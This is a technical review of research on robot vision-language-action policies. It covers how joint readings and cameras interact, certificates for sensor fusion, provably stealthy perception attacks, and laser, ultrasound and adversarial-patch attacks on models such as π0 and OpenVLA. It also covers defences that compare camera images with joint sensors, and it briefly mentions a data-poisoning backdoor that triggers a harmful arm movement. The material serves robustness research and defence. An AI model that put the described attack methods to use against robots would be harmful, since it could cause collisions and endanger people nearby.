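Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* that a robot's joint readings can make a policy less successful because they are much simpler than the camera images. They trained policies with and without the position, orientation and opening of the gripper. Adding this information lowered the success rate in all eight simulated tasks, and the average fell from 73% to 63%. On real robots, the policies that used only vision succeeded in 76 of 120 runs, and those that used both inputs succeeded in 52.

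To find out when the damage occurs, the team ran an assembly task with the vision-only policy and let the other policy take over for ten steps at a time. Switching made little difference while the arm continued a movement, but noticeably lowered the success rate when the arm had to change its movement and locate a part whose location can't be determined from the gripper's own position.

Lu and colleagues trace this to training. The network's prediction depends on a sum of visual and joint features, and the prediction error trains both. Because the joint readings are short and direct, the network quickly learns to reduce the error with them, which leaves little error to improve its use of the images. Their remedy, GAP, slows the learning of the joint features when the robot is likely to be changing its movement. With GAP, policies that used both inputs succeeded in 99 of the 120 real runs.

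The same happened with Octo, a VLA model. Its average success over four simulated tasks was 83% with vision alone, 73% with joint readings added and 90% with GAP. Joint readings are therefore useful, but ordinary training did not teach these policies to use them well.

*ReViP* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tests what π0 does when its inputs conflict. A real robot had to pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere, but the researchers closed the gripper too early. The joint readings then suggested a successful grasp, while the cameras showed that the gripper was empty. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the goal without the cup. Setting the joint readings to zero reduced this to 17 trials, but success on the normal task fell from 70% to 40%.

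No sensor gave a false reading in this experiment. The gripper was closed, and π0 had apparently learned to treat a closed gripper as a sign that it was holding the cup. Consistent sensors would not have helped, because the error was in what the policy inferred from them.

ReViP adds a second vision-language model that describes the current stage of the task, such as whether an object has fallen, and uses the description to adjust the policy's visual features. It raised success by 26% over π0 on simulated tasks with dropped or moved objects. But the second model uses the same camera images, so it does not provide independent protection against a corrupted camera.

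Policies can also rely too heavily on vision. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes VLA policies that follow familiar visual cues instead of the instruction. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) cites evidence that vision dominates in some cases and joint readings in others. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (2026) reports that policies can depend on a sensor even when it provides no useful information. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) investigates whether the starting position of a humanoid robot's arms affects its choice of movement.

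The number of sensors on a robot is therefore a poor guide to how many the policy uses at a given moment. Restoring the balance between sensors helps with ordinary errors, but it does not make a policy discount a false reading. If three sensors read 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 metres and the last is false, their mean gives all three equal weight and is still wrong by more than two metres.

### What certificates for learned fusion cover

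Some proofs apply to networks that combine sensors. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies networks that use camera and LiDAR data to detect the car in front. The certificates cover attacks that turn that car by any angle up to a limit, or change its distance within a set range.

The method is a form of randomized smoothing. The system adds random noise to the input many times and uses the median of the network's outputs. Huang and colleagues calculate the outputs for angles 0.1 degrees apart and then bound what can happen in between. Suppose that, between neighbouring angles, the image changes by at most Mₓ and the point cloud by at most Mₚ, and that the added noise has standard deviations σₓ and σₚ. The median confidence then cannot fall below this percentile of the confidences at the calculated angles:

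q = Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If the square root equals 1, q is about 0.16, so the new median can be as low as the 16th percentile at one of the calculated angles. The percentiles come from random samples, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Huang and colleagues tested four networks in 62 simulated scenes. The table shows the share of scenes in which they could certify that the volume overlap between the predicted and true boxes would stay above 0.5.

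| Network | Sensors | Up to 10° | Up to 20° | Up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Camera and LiDAR | 100% | 69.35% | 53.23% |
| FocalsConv | Camera and LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline gain of 53.23% over single-sensor networks comes from CLOCs at 30 degrees. At 20 degrees, the LiDAR-only network did better, and the other fusion network, FocalsConv, got no certificate at any of these angles. FocalsConv did best on a different measure, whether the network stays at least 80% confident that a car is there, and got certificates in every scene. So the benefit depends on how a network combines its sensors and on what the certificate has to guarantee.

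A turned car is a real change that both sensors record correctly, but the certificate does not cover false camera images. If an attacker replaced the whole image, Mₓ would be many times larger than σₓ and q would be almost zero, so the certificate would guarantee only the lowest confidence in the sample.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes a limit on how many elements of each input, such as pixels or video frames, the attacker can alter. The method repeatedly draws a small random sample of elements from each input, has the network predict from that sample alone, and chooses the most common prediction as the winner. If a share c of all possible samples contains no altered element, the attacker can move at most a share 1 − c of the votes from the winner to the runner-up. The result therefore stands if the winner leads by at least 2(1 − c).

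In one test, a network recognised emotions from 108 image frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each sample contained 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames. If the attacker alters eight frames of each kind, about 61% of the samples contain no altered frames, and the winning emotion needs a lead of 78 percentage points. The method certified more than 40% of the test cases under these conditions. With ten altered frames of each kind, the required lead rises to 93 points. The test used 100 samples per case, which is too few to establish that lead at the required confidence even if all 100 agree, so the method certified no cases.

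The formula also gives no guarantee when an attacker corrupts an entire sensor. Every sample that uses the sensor then contains an altered element, so c is zero and the winner would need a lead of 200 points, which is impossible. The only way to avoid this is to leave the sensor out entirely. The same limit applies to the second test, which identified the road surface in colour and depth images. CertVLA, a certified defence for VLA policies, also assumes that an attacker can change only a limited amount of the image.

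Both certificates also cover only one prediction at a time. A robot's movement changes its next camera image, so a proof for a whole task would have to cover every image the robot could encounter.

### Attacks that no detector can catch

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, analyse this loop of sensing and movement directly. They describe it as follows:

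xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) + Buₜ + wₜ

uₜ = π(zₜ, yₜ)

The state xₜ changes according to the system's own dynamics f, the command uₜ and random disturbances wₜ. The controller π can be any function, including an end-to-end policy, that computes the command from the camera image zₜ and the other sensor readings yₜ. A separate anomaly detector receives the other readings and a position or angle that a second network estimates from the image. The attacker knows the system and can replace the image and, where necessary, the other readings.

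A detector that guesses at random has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than that. This happens only if the readings under attack follow exactly the same probability distribution as normal readings. In a weaker version, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most a small amount ε. If ε is 0.05, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate detects the attack at most 10% of the time.

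Attacks that keep sensor readings looking normal can provably push a system far from safety under two main conditions. One is that the system is unstable without control, like an upright pendulum that falls when nobody balances it. The faster it would fall, the more vulnerable it is, because a controller can't correct an error that its readings don't show. The other is that the controlled system returns quickly to its target. This is normally a sign of good control, but it also helps the readings look normal during an attack.

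An attack can be almost as hard to detect as one that meets the strict definition if the attacker has an almost exact estimate of the system's current state. Otherwise, attacks that cause more damage are generally easier to detect. Linear systems are an exception because the attacker does not need the estimate.

In one simulation, a controller balanced a pendulum using a camera and a sensor for its angular speed. In another, a controller kept a car in its lane at 25 m/s using a camera and a heading sensor. Both systems left their safe range under attack. For the car, two standard detectors raised alarms, on average over 1,000 runs, no more often than before the attack.

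In both simulations, the attacker falsified the camera and the other sensor together. Khazraei and colleagues note that an attacker may need to corrupt sensors besides the camera to stay undetected. Their result is compatible with the guarantees, which never covered an attack on every sensor. It also supports using redundant sensors, since one uncompromised sensor that measures the relevant quantity can reveal the attack if some component compares its readings with those of the other sensors.

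The proofs cover both end-to-end policies and modular systems, so the result does not show that end-to-end policies are weaker. The result also assumes a stronger attacker than someone with a printed patch. Khazraei and colleagues say that replacing the images may require access to the camera's software or its connection to the controller.

The conditions apply more closely to a humanoid robot, which must keep its balance, than to a fixed arm whose motors hold their position when commands stop. The arm may still be vulnerable, because the conditions are sufficient for an attack to exist but not necessary. The paper suggests that stability without control can protect a system, but it gives no formal analysis of this.

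### Fusing before the policy

A guarantee is lost if the policy contains nothing that the theorem describes, such as an estimate with a known error, and unproven if the policy might have the required property but nobody has shown that it does. A designer can restore some guarantees by combining the sensor readings first and giving the policy only the result.

| Property | End-to-end policy | Fusion before the policy |
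|---|---|---|
| The estimate stays within a known error despite a limited number of false sensors | Lost, because there is no separate estimate | Holds for the fused estimate, if the theorem's conditions hold |
| One false sensor cannot change the movement by more than a known amount | Unproven | Holds only with a known limit on how strongly the policy reacts to its input |
| The robot completes its task safely | Unproven | Unproven |
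| No method can recover the state from the readings in every case if half or more of the sensors are false | Still applies | Still applies |

If three sensors read 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 metres, a fusion step that takes the median passes 1.1 metres to the policy. If each centimetre of error in that distance changes the policy's movement by at most 2 cm, a 10 cm error changes it by at most 20 cm. Without such a limit, a small error left after fusion could cause a large change in movement.

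This works only if the fused value is the policy's only source of information about the distance. VLA policies also receive the camera images, and a false image can influence the movement directly, regardless of the fused value. Removing the images would prevent this, but a VLA policy needs them to recognise objects and follow instructions. A designer who keeps the images can instead use the fused estimate outside the policy, to check the movements the policy proposes.

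## Robot arms with several cameras under attack

When one camera image is false, a second camera helps a VLA policy only if the policy has learned to rely on the correct image. In simulation, policies with several cameras have withstood interference that completely stopped a single-camera policy, but most of that advantage disappeared on a real arm.

### Interference with the cameras, simulated and real

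*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four VLA policies against eight kinds of attack, six on cameras and two on microphones. OpenVLA receives one image, while OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast receive several. π0-fast is a variant of π0 that generates its movements one symbol at a time. The team first reproduced the effects of each attack in LIBERO at three strengths. They then attacked the sensors of a real Franka arm that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The arm had one camera facing the table and another on its wrist.

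Each table cell gives the average success rate over the four LIBERO suites at medium strength, followed by the number of successes in ten runs on the real arm.

| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%, 5 of 10 | 97%, 8 of 10 | 94%, 10 of 10 | 86%, 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 53%, 0 of 10 | 95%, 0 of 10 | 92%, 0 of 10 | 84%, 0 of 10 |
| Projected light | 42%, 0 of 10 | 96%, 1 of 10 | 91%, 1 of 10 | 85%, 0 of 10 |
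| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 43%, 0 of 10 | 96%, 0 of 10 | 92%, 6 of 10 | 84%, 0 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4%, 0 of 10 | 75%, 0 of 10 | 84%, 0 of 10 | 81%, 0 of 10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 24%, 0 of 10 | 90%, 0 of 10 | 90%, 3 of 10 | 79%, 0 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%, 0 of 10 | 68%, 0 of 10 | 89%, 1 of 10 | 79%, 0 of 10 |

Ultrasound blur produced the widest gap between models in simulation. OpenVLA's success rate was 0% to 0.2% across the suites, while π0's was 73% to 97%. Lu, Chen and colleagues attribute the resilience of π0 and π0-fast to their use of several cameras, and OpenVLA-OFT's to its cameras and joint readings.

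The number of cameras can't be the whole explanation. OpenVLA-OFT also has several, yet the same blur cut its success to 51% in the Object suite and 36% in the Long suite, compared with 97% and 73% for π0. The two models differ in their underlying vision-language model, their training data and how they generate movements. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are a closer match because they share a base model, but OpenVLA-OFT adds cameras, joint readings and action chunks, any of which could account for part of its lead over OpenVLA.

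On the real arm, the three policies with several cameras completed 12 of 180 runs under camera interference, and π0 accounted for 11 of those 12. Some failures were dangerous, with grippers dropping objects and arms colliding with their surroundings.

### Why simulation and reality disagree

Lu, Chen and colleagues' simulated and real results agree on the direction of the effect but not its size, although the team considers the agreement strong. If π0's real success rate under ultrasound blur were 73%, its lowest in simulation at medium strength, the chance of at most one success in ten runs would be about 1 in 20,000.

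The real interference may have been stronger than the simulator's medium level, although the team chose its settings in the simulator. Strength alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because π0 averaged 76% success under electromagnetic truncation even at the highest simulated strength but failed all ten runs on the real arm.

Whether the results support redundancy depends mostly on how many cameras the interference reached. The paper describes each simulated attack as a change to one image, but doesn't specify whether this applied to one camera or all of them. It doesn't specify this for the real arm either. If the simulation disturbed only one camera, π0 still had a correct view, and its high success rate is evidence that redundancy works. If it disturbed both, the result shows only that π0 tolerates poor images. The real arm's two cameras were the same model, so a single attack could plausibly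 disrupt both in the same way.

Familiarity with the task may matter too. The team trained the policies for the real arm on one hour of demonstrations, whereas LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations for every task and tests the policies in very similar scenes. Lu, Chen and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised which movements go with which scene and instruction. They also found that OpenVLA-OFT completed 98% of runs in the Object suite with no instruction at all, which shows how much of a task can be inferred from a LIBERO scene alone. A policy that has memorised a task may need only a rough view of the scene, so it would seem robust to interference until someone moved the objects, as LIBERO-PRO did.

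### Extra cameras do not protect the instruction

The microphone attacks targeted an input that has no duplicate. When Lu, Chen and colleagues added a false voice command to the real one in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 7% in the Spatial suite and to zero in the other three. π0 succeeded in 57% to 92% of runs, and π0-fast in 64% to 98%. On the real arm, OpenVLA-OFT failed all ten runs, while π0 and π0-fast each completed nine.

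The team attributes OpenVLA-OFT's failure to a component that adjusts its visual features to the instruction. This component improves normal use by making the policy follow instructions more closely, but it made this attack worse because the policy also follows false instructions more closely.

Drowning out the voice command left π0 with 5% to 28% success in simulation and no successes on the real arm, where OpenVLA-OFT completed seven of ten runs. In the Goal suite, where several tasks share the same scene, no policy succeeded in more than about 10% of runs, because the images alone don't show which task to do.

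The instruction came from a single source in all of these tests, so the robot could not tolerate an attack on that source, however many cameras it had. To detect a false command, a robot would have to compare it with a second source, such as a typed copy of the task.

### Training on disturbed images

Lu, Chen and colleagues also retrained the policies on data in which 30% of the examples contained simulated camera interference. Under medium ultrasound blur, average success rose from almost zero to 44% for OpenVLA, from 68% to 97% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 89% to 93% for π0. Without interference, no policy's average success fell by more than three percentage points after retraining.

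The gains were uneven. OpenVLA improved only from 42% to 45% under projected light, and from 4% to 16% under electromagnetic truncation. The tests used the same six kinds of interference as the training and took place in simulation, so they are weak evidence that the method would work against a new kind of attack or on a real arm. Like the training methods for camera and LiDAR networks, this method does not create an attack budget.

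In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) retrained only the part of OpenVLA that processes images. They trained it to produce similar features for a picture with and without an adversarial patch, while keeping its features for normal pictures close to the originals. They chose OpenVLA because it was the least robust of the policies they attacked. The training made OpenVLA more resistant to their own patches and to those from an earlier study.

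Adversarial training can weaken a policy in ways that standard tasks don't reveal. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) used a real robot arm to study lighting attacks on SmolVLA, a small VLA policy. Ordinary adversarial training taught the policy to largely ignore colour. On tasks that depend on colour, its success rate without an attack fell from 78.8% to at most 48.8%. The researchers revealed the problem by testing the policy on grey images, on which it still did well. Their alternative, ChromaGuard, preserves colour information during training and reached a success rate of 95.0% without an attack and 88.8% under attack.

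A second camera would not make up for this loss if the same network processed its images, because the network would ignore their colour too.

### Patches and objects that several cameras see

A patch or object in the workspace can appear in every camera's view, whereas interference may leave one camera untouched. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested printed patterns visible to both a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Two of their five policies, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, are VLAs. The other three are world action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The team developed two patches on one of these, FastWAM, and used them unchanged on the others. The table shows average success over 400 simulated runs per policy and condition.

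| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 96% | 62% | 33% and 35% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92% | 37% and 42% |
| Cosmos Policy | 99% | 86% | 39% and 41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 88% | 49% and 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76% | 24% and 26% |

The random pattern causes part of the damage. In the Long suite, it alone cut π0's success from 85% to 44%. Across all four suites, it lowered π0's success by an average of 17 percentage points, and the adversarial patches lowered it by at least 50 points more. The team also printed both patches and found that they disrupted a real robot.

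π0's two cameras did not give it a clear advantage over a single-camera policy. It failed in about three quarters of these runs. A patch that Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* made OpenVLA fail in 72% to 90% of runs, depending on the suite. The patches and test conditions differ, so these figures can't rank the two policies.

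In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a single patch remained effective across different models, tasks and viewpoints, in simulation and on physical robots. Later comparisons found a smaller effect. In tests by Liu, Lin and colleagues, π0 still succeeded 49% of the time against an adapted version of the patch, and OpenVLA-OFT 66%. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 84% success for π0.5 with this type of patch, only slightly below the 87% with random patches. Both teams were presenting their own attacks, so they had a reason to compare them with weaker ones, but their results show that a patch can be much less effective on a model it was not developed on.

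A moving wrist camera offers some protection against flat patches because it often sees them at an angle. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a learned policy that guides a gripper to a target and is simpler than a VLA. In simulation, a flat patch drew the gripper towards itself in 40% of runs, and a textured three-dimensional object did so in 58%. When the researchers added a second camera beside the first, an object designed for one camera made the robot miss its target in 79% of runs, down from 81%, and drew the gripper to itself in 63%, down from 79%. The second camera added little protection because neighbouring cameras see almost the same thing. On a real robot with a single wrist camera, such objects caused failure in 60% to 77% of runs.

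More cameras in different positions did not prevent failures either. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested π0 and another VLA policy, RDT, on a two-armed robot with three cameras. A small textured ball reduced their average success in simulation by 31% to 40%. Success still declined considerably when only one camera could see the ball, so two unaffected views were not enough to correct the error.

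### When one false image is enough

Before these results, π0 had a reputation for robustness. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested widely used VLA policies with 17 kinds of disturbance to their actions, instructions, surroundings and observations, and π0 did best. The policies were most fragile to disturbances in their actions. Extra cameras can't prevent these errors, because they arise after the policy has processed its images, but a correct view may help the robot recover.

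Earlier methods for making policies robust to visual disturbances did not protect them against the other kinds. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore developed RobustVLA, which trains a policy against the worst noise in its actions and teaches it to act consistently when its inputs change in ways that don't affect the task. RobustVLA raised the success rate across the 17 disturbances by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA.

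In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) call the apparent robustness of π0-type models "largely illusory". These models refine random numbers into a movement over several steps, and earlier attacks were not designed around this process. Tae and Lee altered about 2% of the wrist camera's image in simulation and left the main camera, the joint readings and the instruction unchanged. π0 then failed 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. A random patch of the same size caused 3.7% to fail, and two earlier attacks caused 13% and 25%. With a larger patch, π0.5 failed 99.3%.

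In five runs that Tae and Lee examined in detail, the robot closed its gripper almost immediately and never came close to the object. The joint readings correctly showed a closed gripper, but they may have worsened the failure, because in the ReViP experiment π0 had acted as if it was holding the cup when its gripper was closed.

The attack has limits. Tae and Lee had full access to the models and inserted the patch into the images digitally. A patch made for π0 made π0.5 fail only 9% of its tasks, and one made for π0.5 made π0 fail 25%. An attacker who doesn't know the model would probably do much worse.

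Liu, Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much an unaltered second view helps. They tested a patterned tablecloth that both cameras could see, and varied which camera's images showed the pattern and which showed a plain cloth. They ran π0.5 on the Object suite 100 times under each condition.

| Images that showed the pattern | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 98% |
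| Main camera only | 88% |
| Wrist camera only | 75% |
| Both | 34% |

Having one unaltered view helped π0.5. With both views altered, it succeeded in 34% of runs, compared with the 65% expected if the losses from the two cameras had simply added up. In 38 starting situations, it succeeded with the pattern in either view alone but failed with the pattern in both. Altering the wrist view caused the larger loss, but this doesn't prove that π0.5 relies more on the wrist camera, because the cloth filled about a third of the wrist image and only 12% of the main one.

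Tae and Lee's attack gives the opposite result for the same policy and the same suite. With only the wrist image altered, π0.5 failed every task it could otherwise complete. The results probably differ because Tae and Lee's attack was fitted more closely to its target. They developed it on π0.5 itself and for a single camera, while Liu, Li and colleagues had developed their pattern on OpenVLA-OFT, with both views in mind. A second camera can therefore reduce the harm from an attack made for another model without making the policy able to withstand every attack on a single camera.

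### How to isolate the effect of a second camera

The tablecloth experiment changed which images were false but always used a policy that had learned with two cameras, so it doesn't show how a policy with one camera would have done. The comparisons between OpenVLA and π0 change the number of cameras, but they also change almost everything else, so a difference in results may not be due to the number of cameras.

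To isolate the effect of the second camera, researchers would train three versions of the same policy on the same demonstrations: one with the main camera, one with the wrist camera and one with both. They would keep the joint readings, the instructions and the length of the action chunks the same. They would test each version from the same starting positions, without an attack and with each of its cameras corrupted in turn. They would also test the two-camera version with both cameras corrupted. Tests with a random pattern of the same size would show how much of the damage any unfamiliar pattern causes. Researchers would also have to adapt the attacks to each version, because a patch made for one may have little effect on another.

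When an attack corrupts the main camera, the two-camera and wrist-only policies still receive the same correct wrist image. If they succeed equally often, the two-camera policy has in effect learned to ignore the false image. If the two-camera policy does worse, the false image is still influencing its movements, and the robot would be safer with its main camera switched off. Comparing the two-camera policy with the main-only policy under the same attack shows how much the second camera contributes.

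*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies how moving the main camera affects policies, and as a control it hides the wrist image during both training and testing. Otherwise, the policies could have relied on the unchanged wrist view, and the results would not have shown how well they handle a moved camera.

On a real arm, researchers would also need to record each camera's output during the attack to know whether one camera or both gave false images. Testing whether a policy can follow a correct majority takes at least three cameras that all see the same object.

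## Checking the camera against the robot's joint sensors

A printed patch can mislead a policy about where the robot's arm is, but it leaves the joint readings correct. Wang and colleagues use those readings to check the policy's vision. Their defence needs no retraining or extra hardware.

### From joint angles to an alarm

The defence depends on how patches change the model's view of the arm. Wang and colleagues studied patches that disrupt many different tasks. They found that some patches make the model detect arm-like features at the patch, as if a second robot were there, while others weaken the features of the real arm. In both cases, the model no longer locates the arm correctly.

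The program first predicts where the arm should appear in the image. It takes surface points on the wrist, palm and gripper from the manufacturer's 3D model and calculates their positions in space from the joint angles. It then projects the points onto the image using the camera's calibrated position and lens data. The vision network divides the image into a grid of cells, and the cells containing projected points form the expected arm region.

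Next, the program estimates where the policy perceives the arm. The network describes each cell by a list of numbers, its features. From 1,000 ordinary training images per LIBERO suite, Wang and colleagues calculated the average and normal spread of these features for arm cells and for background cells. A cell scores high if its features fit the arm's pattern much better than the background's. The program converts the scores into weights πₖ that add up to 1 over the whole image, and calculates the discrepancy:

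D = √(Σₖ πₖdₖ²)

Here dₖ is the distance from cell k to the nearest cell of the expected arm region, so D is zero when all the weight lies in that region. If a patch six cells away draws 10% of the weight, D is √(0.1 × 36), or about 1.9 cells. If it draws half, D is about 4.2 cells.

An alarm goes off when D exceeds a threshold, which the team set without using any attacks. They added patches of random noise to normal images and chose a value that D exceeded for fewer than 5% of them.

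After an alarm, the program ranks the cells outside the expected arm region by how much they contribute to D. It hides them from the vision network one at a time, starting with the largest contributor, until D falls below the threshold or the number of hidden cells reaches a limit. The policy then computes the robot's movement from the remaining cells.

### How reliably the check detects patches

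Wang and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0 in LIBERO against several published patch attacks and a "phantom robot", an image of a second arm added to the scene. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Averaged over LIBERO's four suites, it ranged from 0.950 to 0.999, depending on the attack and the policy.

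The joint check had only a small advantage over image-only detectors against ordinary patches. Deep kNN, an image-only method that looks for unusual features, reached at least 0.942 on OpenVLA and was slightly better than the joint check on π0. The advantage was much larger against the phantom robot, where the joint check reached 0.974 on OpenVLA and 0.950 on π0, compared with 0.781 and 0.713 for the best image-only results. A picture of a robot arm looks normal in a robot's workspace, so a detector needs other evidence that no arm is there.

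At the chosen threshold, the check detected 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. OpenVLA processes a new image at every step, so a run of 200 steps would produce about three false alarms on average. Changes in lighting and background had little effect on detection, with an AUROC of at least 0.905 for every attack. Turning the camera by 5 degrees without recalibrating it also raised D, which separated turned from unturned views with an AUROC of about 0.95. The check can therefore reveal that someone has bumped the camera, but an alarm doesn't prove an attack, and hiding parts of the image can't correct the camera's angle.

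### How much of the task performance returns

The table shows success rates for 100 runs per suite and condition. Ranges cover the eight attacks on OpenVLA and the four on π0.

| Suite | OpenVLA, no attack | OpenVLA, attacked | OpenVLA, attacked with defence | π0, no attack | π0, attacked | π0, attacked with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 78% | 0–6% | 58–69% | 95% | 12–72% | 83–94% |
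| Object | 73% | 0–7% | 64–75% | 95% | 25–97% | 95–98% |
| Goal | 68% | 0–10% | 66–71% | 93% | 36–94% | 81–94% |
| Long | 53% | 0–7% | 40–51% | 85% | 8–70% | 73–84% |

The defence restored most of the lost performance. In the Spatial suite, it raised π0's success rate from 12% to 84% under the most harmful patch. Without an attack, the defence changed success by at most three percentage points, so the false alarms did little harm.

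It is slightly unclear which runs these rates cover. The paper describes the runs as having "adversarial attacks detected by our VPC detector" (VPC stands for visual-proprioceptive consistency), which could mean that the detector was running or that the team counted only runs in which it raised an alarm. The rates without the defence match those in a separate table of attack results that does not involve the detector, which suggests that the team did not select runs. Selection would also make little difference. If the detector caught only 95.8% of runs (its average rate for single images in π0's Spatial suite) and every other run failed, the 84% would fall to about 80%.

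On a real WidowX arm that had to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 runs without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, it succeeded in 16 of 20 attacked runs. The detector raised an alarm in all 20, so this result does not leave out undetected attacks. This is good evidence that the method can work outside simulation, but it covers only one task and one type of patch. With so few runs, the true success rate under attack with the defence could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

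In the two adaptive tests, patches designed to preserve the arm's features or to keep D low did about as little harm as random noise once those aims were weighted heavily enough. Both tests modified the same earlier attack and used only OpenVLA in the Spatial suite, so other adaptive attacks remain untested. The team also did not test an attack like Tae and Lee's, which made π0 fail by altering only the wrist camera's image.

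### What the comparison can and cannot protect

The check compares two measurements of the arm's position, one from the joint sensors and one that the vision network estimates from the camera image. The second measurement needs to include the network because the camera records an adversarial patch correctly, and the error occurs when the network processes the image.

The joint sensors already provide the arm's position, so comparing it with where the policy perceives the arm in the camera image tests the policy's vision. If the two disagree, the policy may also be misperceiving the rest of the scene. It may still be wrong about the bowl even when they agree.

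Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They expect attacks on object perception to require detailed knowledge of the task, which would make them harder to reuse. *One Patch, Many Policies* casts some doubt on this. Liu and colleagues designed patches to disrupt the handling of a chosen object, prepared each patch for several tasks at once, and found that it worked on policies it was not developed on. The joint check might still detect these patches if they also disturb the arm's features, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on them.

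This method also has no provable guarantee. Interval fusion needs a known limit on each uncompromised sensor's error, but D is computed from learned features without such a limit, and its threshold is based on how often normal images exceeded it in the past. There is no bound on how wrong the policy's movement may be when D stays below the threshold.

### Which of the two to trust

When the camera and the joint sensors disagree, Wang and colleagues assume the joint readings are correct. This assumption is reasonable if the attack is a printed patch, but not if the attacker has broken into the robot's controller.

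*ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite case, in which attackers make a factory robot report normal joint angles while it moves differently. An overhead camera that the robot's controller cannot access films the arm, and a program estimates the joint angles from the arm's outline. The program raises an alarm if its estimates differ from the reported angles by more than normal variation would explain. In tests on a real factory arm, the researchers replayed old joint readings while the gripper's position was off by 0.2 to 5 cm, and the program detected even the smallest deviations soon after they began.

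The estimated angles were off by 2.1 degrees on average, and an error of 2 degrees moves the end of a one-metre arm by about 3.5 cm. The program can still detect a deviation of 2 mm because the arm repeats the same movement in every cycle, so it can learn the usual error at each moment. A VLA policy's movements vary with the scene, so this precision is much harder to reach. Aftabi and colleagues say that less repetitive work may require several cameras or richer visual information. They set the threshold so that 0.5% of normal images raise an alarm, or about three in each 21-second cycle.

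Given the same disagreement between the camera and the joint sensors, one system would discount the camera and the other the joint sensors. A robot can stop its arm without determining which reading is wrong, but it must determine this to continue the task with a corrected reading. A third measurement could help, and Aftabi and colleagues suggest the current drawn by the motors.

Some attacks involve no false joint readings. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes one that tampers with training data so that a particular starting position of the arm later triggers a harmful action. The arm really is in that position, so the camera and the joint sensors agree, and comparing them does not reveal the attack.

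### ActFovea and RECLAIM

Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first to use joint readings to defend VLA models against adversarial attacks. A few months earlier, *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had compared camera images with joint readings. Its system uses the joint readings and recent commands to predict where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should move. The paper did not test patches optimised to fool the policy.

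ActFovea raised π0's success rate in LIBERO from 49.3% to 90.3% when a fixed checkered pattern covered part of both camera images. This is weak evidence that the joint check works, because the system located the pattern by its sudden appearance and repaired the images using a clean one from earlier in the run. If the pattern were present from the start, the system would have no clean image to use.

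Frozen images test the comparison better because the joint readings keep changing while the picture does not. In all 2,000 runs with a frozen image, ActFovea brought the arm to a safe stop, on average two small steps after detection. A simpler rule that used only the age and repetition of images also kept the arm still in 96.55% of its decisions. Yu and colleagues still count all of the simpler rule's runs as unprotected because it never declared a final stop, so the contrast between the two methods in their results overstates the benefit of the joint readings.

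*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's geometry to avoid flagging the arm as a patch. The defence looks for image regions that keep attracting the policy's attention, meaning the weight its network gives to each part of the image. Both patches and the arm attract attention, so RECLAIM projects the arm onto the image and multiplies the attention in each cell by e^(−G), where G runs from 0 for cells without the arm to 1 for cells it fully covers. This reduces attention in fully covered cells to about 37% of its original value. RECLAIM then treats the regions with the most remaining attention as suspect.

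RECLAIM then tries up to nine edits on each suspect region, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings. It prioritises edits that shift the policy's attention away from the region and reduce the uncertainty in its prediction of the next movement. It accepts an edit only if a different type of edit produces a similar distribution of attention over the rest of the image. It keeps the accepted edit for as long as that edit remains valid, and repeats the full search every 20 steps.

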